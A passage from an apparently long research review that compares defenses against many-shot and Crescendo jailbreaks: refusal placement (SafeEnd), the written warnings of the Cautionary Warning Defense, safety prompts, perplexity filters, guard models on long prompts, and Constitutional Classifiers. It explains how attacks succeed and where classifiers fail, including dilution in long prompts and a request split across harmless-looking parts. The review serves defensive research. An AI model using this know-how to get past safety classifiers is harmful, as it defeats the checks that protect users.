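| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0.0% | 42.0% → 0.0% |
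| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 43.5% → 3.8% | 50.0% → 4.2% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that Llama's average fell from 76.7% to 2.8%, although the eight figures in their table average 2.3%. Qwen's fell from 45.2% to 1.9%. Two methods that fine-tune the model on safety data, MTSA and MUSE, left Llama at 33.3% and 30.3%. If SafeEnd really works as a single small step of implicit fine-tuning, it is odd that it did so much better than hours of actual fine-tuning.

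Chen and colleagues also varied the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256. With SafeEnd, the ASR never rose above 4.2% on Llama or 3.5% on Qwen.

The length tests add to the earlier doubt, raised by Qwen's results, about whether the main results used 32 harmful demonstrations. Undefended Llama's 63.5% in the main results also matches its highest rate in the length tests, which it reached at 64 demonstrations. The main results may therefore report each model's highest ASR across all lengths. SafeEnd would still look strong, since its ASR was low at every length, but it would reduce Qwen's ASR at 32 demonstrations by around 20 points instead of 36.

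It's also hard to tell how strong these attacks were compared with other researchers'. With the same two models, the same judge and 32 demonstrations, Ma and colleagues measured undefended ASRs of 38% on HarmBench and 32% on AdvBench for Llama, both far below Chen and colleagues' figures. For Qwen they measured 51% and 9%, one higher than Chen and colleagues' figure and the other much lower. Ma and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three tries worked, which should have raised all their rates. The choice of demonstrations probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues made theirs very uniform, with every question beginning "How can I" and every answer written as a bulleted list.

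### The position test

Chen and colleagues tested whether placement mattered by putting the refusal at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the attack, or at the end, after the target query. They used Llama 3.1 8B, again with a label of 32 demonstrations.

| Attack and test set | No refusal | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
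| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

A refusal example lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 5 to 6 points at the start of the prompt and by 21 to 24 points in the middle, with little difference between attacks. At the end of the prompt, it lowered the ASR to nearly zero.

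Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the start of the prompt is a poor place for refusals. They put refusals before attacks on the same Llama model, using 50 AdvBench requests. With the examples from the original ICD paper, the ASR stayed at 48% against 64 harmful demonstrations and rose from 42% to 46% against 128. With refusals from their own dataset, it rose to 52% and 48%. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so these increases may be noise, but the refusals showed no benefit.

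### Why adding up the updates doesn't explain it

Chen and colleagues describe the combined effect of the attack and the defense as a sum:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The refusal pushes the activation in the opposite direction from the harmful demonstrations. This formula adds these effects, and their order doesn't change the sum, so it predicts, like the log-odds formula, that the refusal's position makes no difference.

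It also requires a single refusal to be extremely strong. In the simplified contest from the previous section, with λ = 0.001 and 0.5 of evidence per harmful demonstration, one refusal would have to offset about 248 harmful demonstrations to hold the ASR near 4% against 256 of them. If the first harmful demonstration still carries 0.5 but the total grows only with the square root of their number, 256 demonstrations carry 16 times as much evidence as the first, and the refusal would need only about 8.5 times as much. This is more plausible, but a refusal that strong should also have worked at the start of the prompt.

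Chen and colleagues attribute the refusal's effect to an imbalance between gradients. They argue that safety training teaches a model to answer many different harmful requests with a narrow range of refusals, so a refusal demonstration would produce a large, concentrated gradient and harmful demonstrations would produce scattered ones. They didn't measure these gradients. The position test counts against this explanation, because the refusal at the start had the same wording as the one at the end.

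A standard calculation suggests the opposite imbalance. A language model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores to probabilities. If it gives a word probability p, the gradient of that word's NLL with respect to its score is −(1 − p). A refusal word with p = 0.99 therefore has a gradient of size 0.01, while a harmful word with p = 0.01 has one of size 0.99. The first-order formula takes every gradient at the original weights, where the model still gives refusals high probability, so a refusal example should barely change the model.

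The theory would fit the results better if each demonstration updated the model before it processed the next one. A refusal after a long run of harmful answers would then be improbable and produce a large gradient, whereas a refusal at the start would already be probable and change the model little. This matches the finding that a refusal works better at the end. However, the updates would have to be large enough to change later gradients, and the first-order approximation requires small updates.

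In real fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients from different refusal examples pointed in almost the same direction, and that the gradient from one example closely resembled that from a whole batch. This helps explain why one example can stand in for many other refusals, but it doesn't explain why one should outweigh hundreds of harmful examples in a prompt. Recovery in their experiments also took a few epochs, or complete passes through the training data, while a model reads SafeEnd's refusal once.

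A more basic problem is that a refusal after the target query can't change the activations at the query, because in models such as Llama each token draws information only from itself and earlier tokens. The refusal can only affect later computation, including the start of the answer. Chen and colleagues plotted the activations under attack but not with SafeEnd added, so their plots don't show where or how far the refusal shifts the activations.

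### Recency as a rival explanation

Recency is a simpler explanation, since the text closest to the answer may have the most influence on it. Chen and colleagues appeal to recency when they suggest that the refusal works better immediately before generation. Recency predicts the order of the results in the position test. It may also explain why SafeEnd held up against 256 harmful demonstrations, because the extra ones all came before the refusal and didn't move it further from the answer.

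Late examples don't always help, though. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models on eight ordinary tasks, including question answering and summarization, with the same five demonstrations in different places in the prompt. The demonstrations usually improved accuracy most near the start of the prompt and least after the user's question. For example, demonstrations at the very start improved 49% of a small Llama 3 model's news summaries, while demonstrations after the request improved 1%. Some larger models were exceptions, such as Llama 3 70B, which did far better on a set of school mathematics problems with the demonstrations at the end.

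Yet in question answering, moving the demonstrations to the end changed more than 30% of the models' answers without making them more accurate. The late demonstrations seem to have disrupted the task more than they taught it. Either effect in a defense would lower the ASR about equally, because a disrupted answer to a harmful request is usually harmless. Cobbina and Zhou's results raise the possibility that SafeEnd also works by distracting the model from the attacker's question.

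### What is the model answering?

SafeEnd places another question and its refusal after the attacker's unanswered question, so it isn't obvious what is left for the model to answer.

Much depends on the template, the markers and labels that software puts around each message. In Llama 3.1's format, every message has a header that names its role, as Ackerman and Panickssery describe. Chen and colleagues print the refusal demonstration with "User" and "Assistant" labels, but not the complete prompt. If the demonstration forms two genuine turns, the model has to begin a new reply straight after a refusal, with no question in between. If it is plain text inside the user's message, the model receives one long message that ends in a refusal and replies to all of it. Chen and colleagues' paper links to its code, which should contain the exact template.

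In either arrangement, the model might refuse the attacker's question, repeat the refusal it has just read, or say something about security checks. All three would count as successes for the defense, because Llama Guard 3 judges whether an answer is unsafe, not whether it addresses the question. Ma and colleagues found that even without a defense, Qwen often replied to harmful requests with harmless, loosely related text, which Llama Guard 3 correctly classified as safe. Distraction prevents harm as effectively as refusal does, but if SafeEnd works by distracting the model, it doesn't restore the model's safety training in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

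The HarmBench results give some reason to suspect distraction. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 26% of HarmBench requests with no attack, again counting a success in any of three tries. The average rate for a single try must have been at least a third of that, or 8.7%. If SafeEnd only cancelled the attack, the model should have returned to its normal rate, but Chen and colleagues report less than half of 8.7% with SafeEnd: 4.2% under many-shot jailbreaking and 0.0% under Crescendo. However, about a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyrighted material, and most models comply with them. Chen and colleagues may have left those requests out, which could account for the gap.

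SafeEnd barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks with harmless questions, so a model must usually still find and answer the user's question then. This is good evidence against simple distraction, provided that the tests on harmful and harmless questions used the same template.

The fall from 42.5% to 4.2% in Chen and colleagues' results combines two effects, because moving the refusal from among the harmful demonstrations to the end puts it after all of them and also after the target query. They didn't test a refusal placed just before the query, which would help separate these effects. It would still follow every harmful demonstration, but the attacker's question would come last and would clearly need an answer. The end is easier to use in practice, because when an attacker writes the whole dialogue inside one message, a defender placing the refusal before the question would have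 to work out where the demonstrations stop and the real question starts.

Another useful control would be to place a harmless question and its complete answer after the target query. If a question about the capital of France lowered the ASR as much as the refusal did, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. It would also help to vary the wording of SafeEnd's question. It begins with "How can I", like all the harmful demonstrations in these tests, so it reads as the next item in the attacker's series. A refusal that matches the series less closely might lower the ASR less.

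Nobody seems to have published these controls or an independent replication of SafeEnd. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, compares sixteen defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, including ICD but not SafeEnd. Wang and colleagues varied the safety instruction that accompanied their refusals, but not the refusals' position. A warning after the user's input would test recency more cleanly, because it comes last without adding a second question.

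## Why did a written warning succeed where refusal examples failed?

The most likely reason is where the warning was placed, though nobody has tested this directly. Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD) lowered the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%, while 20 refusal examples in the same test lowered it only to 54%. The refusals all came before the attack, whereas CWD put text before and after it. In other tests, a refusal example placed after the attack worked well, and written instructions placed before it sometimes had little effect.

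### The two warnings

In CWD, Anil and colleagues added fixed text before and after the user's input. In a short paragraph before the input, they told the model that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. They asked it to think before answering and said it could refuse. They added that the question might be harmless, so the model should judge its intent carefully. In a single line in parentheses after the input, they reminded the model to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles.

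Neither text mentions example dialogues or names any kind of harm. The opening paragraph warns about a question, although most of a many-shot attack consists of answers. It also doesn't explain the model's principles, so it relies on what the model learned about refusing during training.

### The test on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested the written warning (CWD) and the refusal examples (ICD) on the same 256 questions with the same attacks. The warning kept the attack success rate low at every attack length.

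The paper reports the fall from 61% to 2% for questions about deception, with 205 demonstrations. If 64 of the questions were about deception, 2% is a single answer, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Its appendix, however, describes the questions as covering every category of harm, in which case 2% would be about five answers out of 256. Either way, the gap between CWD and ICD is far too large to be due to chance. On the log-odds scale used earlier, CWD lowered the attack's success by about 4.3, fifteen times as much as the 20 refusals did.

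CWD's effect on the power law is less clear, because Anil and colleagues didn't publish the NLL of harmful answers with the warnings in place. CWD may have flattened the slope, or it may only have raised C, in which case an attack with more than 205 demonstrations could still succeed.

### A fixed warning, not a classifier

Several accounts of this result credit a classifier. The confusion probably began with Anthropic's blog post about the paper, in which Anil and colleagues reported more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". They compared these methods to how Anthropic identifies questions about elections and adds context to them. They then credited "one such technique" with the drop from 61% to 2%.

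The technology news site DIGIT attributed the figure to "classification and contextualisation". Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows to Jailbreak* also listed it under classifying and modifying prompts, although the article mentions CWD by name.

The paper's figure comes from adding the same two warnings to every prompt. The experiment used a classifier only to judge the model's answers afterwards, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier can detect many-shot attacks. A system that added warnings only to flagged prompts would leave the model undefended against any attack it missed. Adding them to every prompt avoids this problem, but harmless prompts get the warnings too.

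### Instruction, position or permission

CWD and ICD differed in several ways, but one possible explanation for the gap is that an instruction states a rule, while an example only adds evidence about how the assistant behaves. In the simplified contest described earlier, each refusal offsets one harmful demonstration, so the attacker can respond by adding more demonstrations. A warning might instead reduce Δ, the evidence that each harmful demonstration carries, by leading the model to treat the dialogue as a possible trick rather than a record of its own behavior.

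Such a reduction in Δ would be much harder for the attacker to overcome. With a starting weight of λ = 0.001 for the harmful source, the attacker needs 14 demonstrations to reach even odds when Δ = 0.5, 28 when Δ = 0.25, and 139 when Δ = 0.05. If the warning reduced Δ to zero, no number of demonstrations would be enough. But a warning might instead shift only the starting odds, as refusals do, which would only delay the attack.

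A second explanation is the warning's position. CWD's closing line and SafeEnd's refusal example both come immediately before the model's answer, but with CWD the attacker's question remains the last one in the prompt. The closing line could still interrupt the attacker's pattern of questions followed directly by answers, because the target query is the only question with a note after it.

The third possible explanation is CWD's explicit permission to refuse. This seems weaker on its own, because 20 examples of the assistant refusing also show that refusal is acceptable. The authority of the system role probably doesn't explain the result either, because Anil and colleagues put the closing line at the end of the user's prompt, after the attacker's text.

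A few changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations.

| Text added to the prompt | What a low ASR would suggest |
|---|---|
| Opening warning only | An instruction can work without coming last |
| Closing reminder only | The opening paragraph isn't necessary |
| The 20 refusals, moved after the target query | Examples work too if they come last |
| A neutral note after the target query, such as one about formatting | Interrupting the pattern is enough |
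| Both warnings, without the permission to refuse | Explicit permission isn't necessary |

Anil and colleagues ran none of these comparisons. They wanted to find out whether any prompt-based defense could stop the attack, before anyone put effort into studying the defense's side effects.

### Weaker written safeguards

Other written safeguards have been much less effective than CWD. In 2023, Xie and colleagues proposed self-reminders, which are instructions the defender adds to remind the model to answer safely. In the preprint of the ICD paper, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues compared a self-reminder with refusal examples on AdvBench. They used two attacks that contain no harmful demonstrations. One added adversarial suffixes found on other models, and the other, PAIR, had a second language model rewrite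 each request repeatedly until it worked.

| Attack and model | ASR without defense | ASR with self-reminder | ASR with two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes, Vicuna | 60% | 39% | 4% |
| Suffixes, Llama 2 | 21% | 14% | 0% |
| Suffixes, Qwen | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| Suffixes, GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 | 26% | 25% | 2% |
| PAIR, Qwen | 43% | 34% | 12% |
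| PAIR, GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 2% |

The self-reminder lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over the eight rows from 33% to 26%, and two refusal examples lowered it to 11%. Against two stronger attacks, which used the model's internal calculations to search for a successful prompt, the self-reminder lowered the ASR by 2 to 19 percentage points on the three open models.

Here the refusal examples worked better than the written instruction, the reverse of the result on Claude 2.0, so a rule is not always more effective than an example. But Wei and colleagues put their reminder only in the system message, at the start of the prompt. The attacker's text, including any suffix, came after it, and nothing repeated the instruction before the model answered. CWD's closing line would have come after the suffix.

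Goal prioritization, which usually means telling a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, also did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests. Against many-shot jailbreaking, it lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 52.0% on HarmBench and from 74.8% to 61.0% on AdvBench. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on HarmBench and from 43.5% to 34.0% on AdvBench. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time without a defense, goal prioritization lowered the rate by about one point.

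These results are slightly better than ICD's with ten refusals in the same tests, but they may not come from a written instruction. Chen and colleagues say their version of goal prioritization generates five candidate answers and ranks them, which added about 7.5 seconds to each response. They cite as its source a paper on training models to prioritize some instructions over others. It's unclear what text, if any, they added to the prompt.

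The self-reminder results are easier to interpret, and they fit with the SafeEnd position test. Both results, along with CWD's success, would make sense if a defense's position mattered more than its form. However, this comparison combines different models and attacks, and some written instructions have worked well at the start of the prompt.

### How safety prompts change a model's response

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies safety prompts, standing instructions placed before the user's message. It tests eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters with three such prompts: Meta's official prompt for Llama 2, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's official prompt.

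The full Llama 2 safety prompt lowered the models' average compliance with 100 AdvBench requests from 49.4% with no safety prompt to 10.3%. When Zheng and colleagues added adversarial suffixes to the requests, the same prompt lowered the average from 54.1% to 13.3%. On Vicuna, it lowered compliance from 46% to 14%, while Wei and colleagues' self-reminder lowered it from 60% to 39%, a much smaller proportional drop. Both teams used the same version of Vicuna and placed their instruction before the request, so the wording may explain part of the difference, though the suffixes and judges also differed.

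The choice of model mattered at least as much. With the Llama 2 prompt, compliance on AdvBench fell from 78% to 1% on a later version of OpenChat 3.5, but only from 86% to 62% on the first Mistral 7B Instruct. CWD's 2% on Claude 2.0 therefore doesn't show how well the same warnings would work on Llama 3.1 8B or any other model.

Zheng and colleagues then considered two explanations for how the safety prompts worked. The prompts might help a model recognize that a request is harmful, or they might make it more willing to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. To tell these apart, they wrote 100 pairs of "How to" questions. Each pair used the same verb for a harmful and a harmless purpose, such as capturing a person and capturing moments with a camera. The two sets also had nearly the same average length, so format and length couldn't explain any difference in the model's response.

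In two-dimensional plots of each model's activations, similar to those Chen and colleagues later made, a straight line could separate most harmful questions from most harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt didn't noticeably improve the separation. It moved both kinds of question in similar directions, usually toward the region where the model refused more often. On these models, safety prompts seem to make refusal more likely in general and do little to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

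The models' answers fit this account. With the full Llama 2 prompt, refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21% on Llama 2 and from 1% to 8% on Vicuna. CWD also includes a statement that the question may be harmless, perhaps to limit this effect, but Anil and colleagues left the study of CWD's side effects to future work.

A warning might therefore work by pushing a request back toward refusal, countering the drift that harmful demonstrations cause. Zheng and colleagues' prompts contained no harmful demonstrations, so their results can't show whether one warning would be enough to counter hundreds of them. The two parts of CWD would also act at different points, because only the opening paragraph comes early enough to affect how the model processes the attack and the target query.

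### Tuning a safety prompt numerically

Zheng and colleagues also tried to make safety prompts more selective. A model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and their method, Directed Representation Optimization, adjusts these numbers for the safety prompt while leaving the model's weights alone. They first fitted a score f that rises as the model becomes more likely to refuse. For each harmful question, they then minimized

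−ln σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀))

and for each harmless question

−ln(1 − σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀)))

Here x₀ is the model's activation with the original safety prompt and x_θ its activation with the adjusted one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. Before adjustment, the difference is zero and both expressions equal 0.69. If the adjusted prompt raises the refusal score by 2, the first expression falls to 0.13 and the second rises to 2.13. Minimizing them pushes harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Two other terms help the model distinguish the two kinds of question and limit unrelated changes to its activations.

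This lowered average compliance on AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%. Refusals of new harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%, so a prompt can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. But a defender couldn't get the same improvement by rewording the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues converted the adjusted numbers back to the nearest words, they nearly always got the original text. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer using a commercial model through its API doesn't have.

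### What happens when examples follow an instruction

A warning at the start of a many-shot attack has to keep working through all the demonstrations that follow it. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on this, having tested role and task instructions against six jailbreaks. With no examples in the prompt, both worked fairly well. On AdvBench, the role instruction cut the average share of unsafe answers across five models from 24.5% to 5.1%, and the task instruction cut it to 8.9%.

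Adding three harmless question-and-answer pairs after the task instruction sometimes undid much of this. Safe responses fell from 96.5% to 75.3% on Qwen-7B-Chat and from 92.7% to 83.0% on Llama 2, but rose from 93.1% to 97.8% on Qwen3-8B. Across all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the harmless pairs lowered the safe-response rate by an average of 3.0 points with the task instruction and 0.6 points with the role instruction. Refusal examples lowered it by 4.0 and 0.9 points. These averages are smaller than the variation between models and datasets, so the examples' effect on a particular system is hard to predict.

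Wang and colleagues give a formula for how examples draw attention away from an instruction. An instruction of L₀ tokens followed by examples totaling L_F tokens receives a share of attention that shrinks in proportion to

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would receive 25% of it alongside 300 tokens of examples, but about 0.14% alongside the 70,000 tokens of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

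By this formula, CWD's two warnings, which total roughly 100 tokens, should have had almost no influence on the longest attacks. They worked anyway, so the amount of text can't be what determines whether a model follows an instruction. Models don't spread their attention evenly, and Wang and colleagues themselves argue that text in the middle of a long prompt has less influence than text at the beginning or end, and CWD puts warnings in both of those places.

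None of Wang and colleagues' examples showed an assistant complying with a harmful request. A closer test would put an instruction before many harmful demonstrations and measure the ASR with and without a reminder at the end. Chen and colleagues cite the paper that introduced CWD but left CWD out of their comparison when they tested SafeEnd. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of CWD, so the evidence for it is still one experiment on a model from 2023.

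## How do classifiers detect a prompt full of harmful examples?

Classifiers detect these prompts mostly by recognizing the harmful text in them. A many-shot prompt contains dozens of harmful answers, so it is more conspicuous than a single harmful request. Many classifiers detect short attacks well but miss more of them as the prompt gets longer. Checking a long prompt in pieces largely fixes this but gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

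### What there is to detect

An input classifier scores the prompt for harm, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold. The most obvious thing to look for is harmful content in the demonstrations. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried ordinary many-shot prompts against Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe). None got through, so the researchers had to alter the attack before they could use it to compare defenses.

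The target query is usually harmful too, and a classifier that sees it without the demonstrations should find it fairly easy to recognize.

Simple rules can also detect signs in the prompt's form, such as a repeated question-and-answer pattern or made-up speaker labels. *SoK* describes guardrails that search for keywords or patterns, alongside others that use trained classifiers, statistics or large language models. But a prompt containing 200 customer emails, each labeled with the correct category, has the same kind of repetition, and people paste chat transcripts into prompts for ordinary reasons. Form is therefore weak evidence unless the content is also suspicious.

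A detector of harmful examples would also miss attacks that rely on length instead, like those that Kim and colleagues tested.

### Why perplexity filters miss fluent attacks

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T)·Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model assigned to token t given the earlier ones. The perplexity would be 20 if every token had a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if every token had a probability of 1/5,000, as might happen in gibberish.

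This makes the filter a reasonable defense against many adversarial suffixes. But harmful demonstrations are usually fluent questions and answers, and the formula doesn't measure harm. Repetition probably lowers their perplexity further, because later harmful answers are more predictable under the power law.

Chen and colleagues, who developed SafeEnd, also tested a perplexity filter. Against many-shot jailbreaking on Llama 3.1 8B, the filter lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 63.5% to 56.5% on HarmBench and from 74.8% to 67.0% on AdvBench. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ASR fell from 39.5% to 35.5% on HarmBench and from 43.5% to 39.0% on AdvBench. They couldn't test the filter on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro because it needs the probability of each token.

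A defender could flag unusually predictable text instead, but an honest list of examples is predictable too.

### How length affects guard models

Developers train guard models mostly on short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open guard models, two at both a strict and a loose setting, on prompts of 256 to about 32,000 words. Each prompt contained one harmful or harmless passage surrounded by neutral text from Wikipedia. On average, the share of harmful prompts that the guards detected was 50 percentage points lower for the longest prompts than for the shortest.

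The longer prompts had more words, and the harmful passage made up a smaller part of them. To separate these effects, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled prompts with only copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with these prompts, and from 76% to 25% when Wikipedia text filled the space. Most of the decline therefore came from the harmful passage making up a smaller part of the prompt.

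A many-shot prompt resembles the second kind because nearly all of it is harmful. Guards should detect it more easily than one harmful paragraph in an encyclopedia, and most did. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that six of the guards detected.

| Guard model | One harmful passage, 256 words | One harmful passage, about 32,000 words | Many-shot attacks, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
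| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 75.0% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 25.1% | 75.6% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1% | 16.9% | 80.6% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 100.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0% | 32.4% | 10.6% |

The guards still did worse on longer many-shot attacks, averaging 93.3% on the shortest and 39.4% on the longest, which were sixteen times as long. Dilution can't easily explain this drop, because these prompts contain little harmless text. Some guards may have received more text than they can process reliably, or the demonstrations may have influenced their verdicts.

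The demonstrations influenced YuFeng-XGuard's output, which didn't follow the required format and contained no usable verdict in 88.1% of cases. A guard model is also a language model, so it can pick up a pattern from the prompt it is supposed to judge.

Chen, Wu and Hu counted these unusable outputs as misses. Treating them as flags instead would have caught about 99% of the attacks. The same guard gave unusable outputs on only 0.2% of the longest Wikipedia-based prompts, so this rule would have caused few false alarms there. Harmless prompts full of examples might produce unusable outputs more often, but the study didn't include any.

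### Judging the whole prompt, its pieces, or the last message

A guard that reads the whole prompt has all the evidence, but that evidence can be diluted, and the demonstrations can influence the guard. The prompt may also be too long for the guard. Llama Guard 2 accepts 8,192 tokens, so Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of longer prompts. This has little effect on detecting a many-shot attack, because the remaining text still includes many demonstrations and the target query. But it would remove a harmful passage in the middle of a long document before the guard could read it.

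Chen, Wu and Hu tried splitting prompts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, with the size depending on the prompt's length. The guard judged each piece separately, and the system flagged the prompt if the guard flagged any piece. They used this as a second check on prompts that the guard had passed as a whole. With this check, all six guards detected every many-shot attack. Splitting works well against these attacks because each demonstration is harmful on its own, and a guard that sees only one or two of them has little pattern to pick up.

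That test contained only attacks, so it couldn't reveal false alarms, and these can accumulate quickly. A 32,000-word prompt has 63 pieces of up to 512 words. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an honest prompt of this length is

1 − 0.995^63 ≈ 27%

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which would make the figure lower, because a document that confuses a guard once may well do so again. In the Wikipedia-based test, which included harmless prompts, splitting raised the six guards' average F1 score from 65 to 82. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of flags that are correct. But harmful prompts were far more common in that test than in ordinary use, so false alarms affected the score less than they would affect real users.

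Splitting a prompt can also hide harm that appears only when the model combines several harmless-looking parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past an earlier input classifier by spreading a request across such parts of a prompt.

Judging only the last message removes both dilution and the demonstrations' influence, if the last message is just the target query. In a related test, Chen, Wu and Hu showed six guards only the harmful passage from each long prompt, and average detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. They already knew where the passage was, but a deployed guard would have to find it. Judging only the last message doesn't help when an attacker writes the whole dialogue inside one message, because that message also contains the demonstrations. It can also miss a request such as "now do the same for the second one", which may be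 harmful only in light of what came before it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the most thoroughly documented of those in commercial use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on data generated from a list of written rules, which they call a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful categories, such as producing restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

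To turn these rules into training data, the researchers used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests covering each category and answered them, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. To make the data more varied, the researchers translated it, paraphrased it, and applied known jailbreaking techniques. They also added a separate pool of harmless prompts and answers. Without the data generated from the rules about harmless content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false alarms.

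Sharma and colleagues got the long attacks in their training data from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones. These attacks and a similar number of harmless prompts made up less than 2% of the data. They left both out of a later version because the supposedly harmless prompts were too close to the prohibited topics. They also applied jailbreaking techniques to the rest of the data, but they withheld some details for security, so it is unclear whether these techniques included many-shot prompts.

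The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that takes the entire dialogue as input. It is instructed to check whether any turn, from the user or the assistant, requests or provides prohibited information. One harmful demonstration should therefore be enough to block a prompt, even if it appears only in a forged assistant reply. But this applies only to the harms a classifier is trained to detect. Sharma and colleagues didn't train the chemical weapons classifier to detect other harms, so a many-shot attack about planning a bank robbery should get past it.

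The output classifier's only input is the model's answer, so demonstrations in the prompt can't influence it directly, even though they can change what the main model writes. After each token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that this classifier mitigates. The input classifier supports the output classifier by blocking prompts designed to disguise the answer, for instance by teaching the model a code.

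Sharma and colleagues measured the ASR in two ways.

| Test | Safety training only | With input classifier | With both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts from human red-teamers | 14% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons | 86% | Not reported | Under 5% |

The rates in the first row are low partly because the prompts were poor attacks. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The second row comes from a better test of the whole system, which used a later version of the classifiers and included kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data.

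Neither row gives a separate result for many-shot jailbreaking, although the automated test drew on published attacks that included it. The red-teaming program offers some indirect evidence, because none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many participants seriously tried it.

### The 2026 successor

The 2025 design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The first could miss a harmful prompt that looked harmless until the model put its parts together, and the second could miss a harmful answer because it hadn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then judges the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it.

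In a many-shot attack, the exchange classifier has more evidence than one that reads only the answer, but it also reads the harmful demonstrations, which may affect its verdict. YuFeng-XGuard's failure is a reason to test whether they do.

In the final version, a cheaper check comes first. A linear probe takes the activations that the main model has already computed and converts them into a probability of harm:

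p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function Zheng and colleagues used. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

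z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

where each z is a score before σ converts it to a probability. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which leans slightly toward harmless. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the best probe alone had an ASR of about 1.4%, and combining it with the classifier lowered the ASR further. But Cunningham and colleagues cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, while the longest attacks on Claude 2.0 reached about 70,000. For the complete system, they report how often red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, which isn't comparable to an ASR.

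Another reason to test the probe on many-shot prompts is that it relies on activations, so the drift toward harmless requests that Chen and colleagues observed might cause it to miss the attack. But the probe also monitors the answer, and a harmful answer could still reveal the attack.

### Retraining a guard after an attack

Peng and colleagues assume that some attacks will always get through, so the defender watches for successful attacks and retrains the guard to recognize them, rather than trying to block everything in advance. This retraining leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

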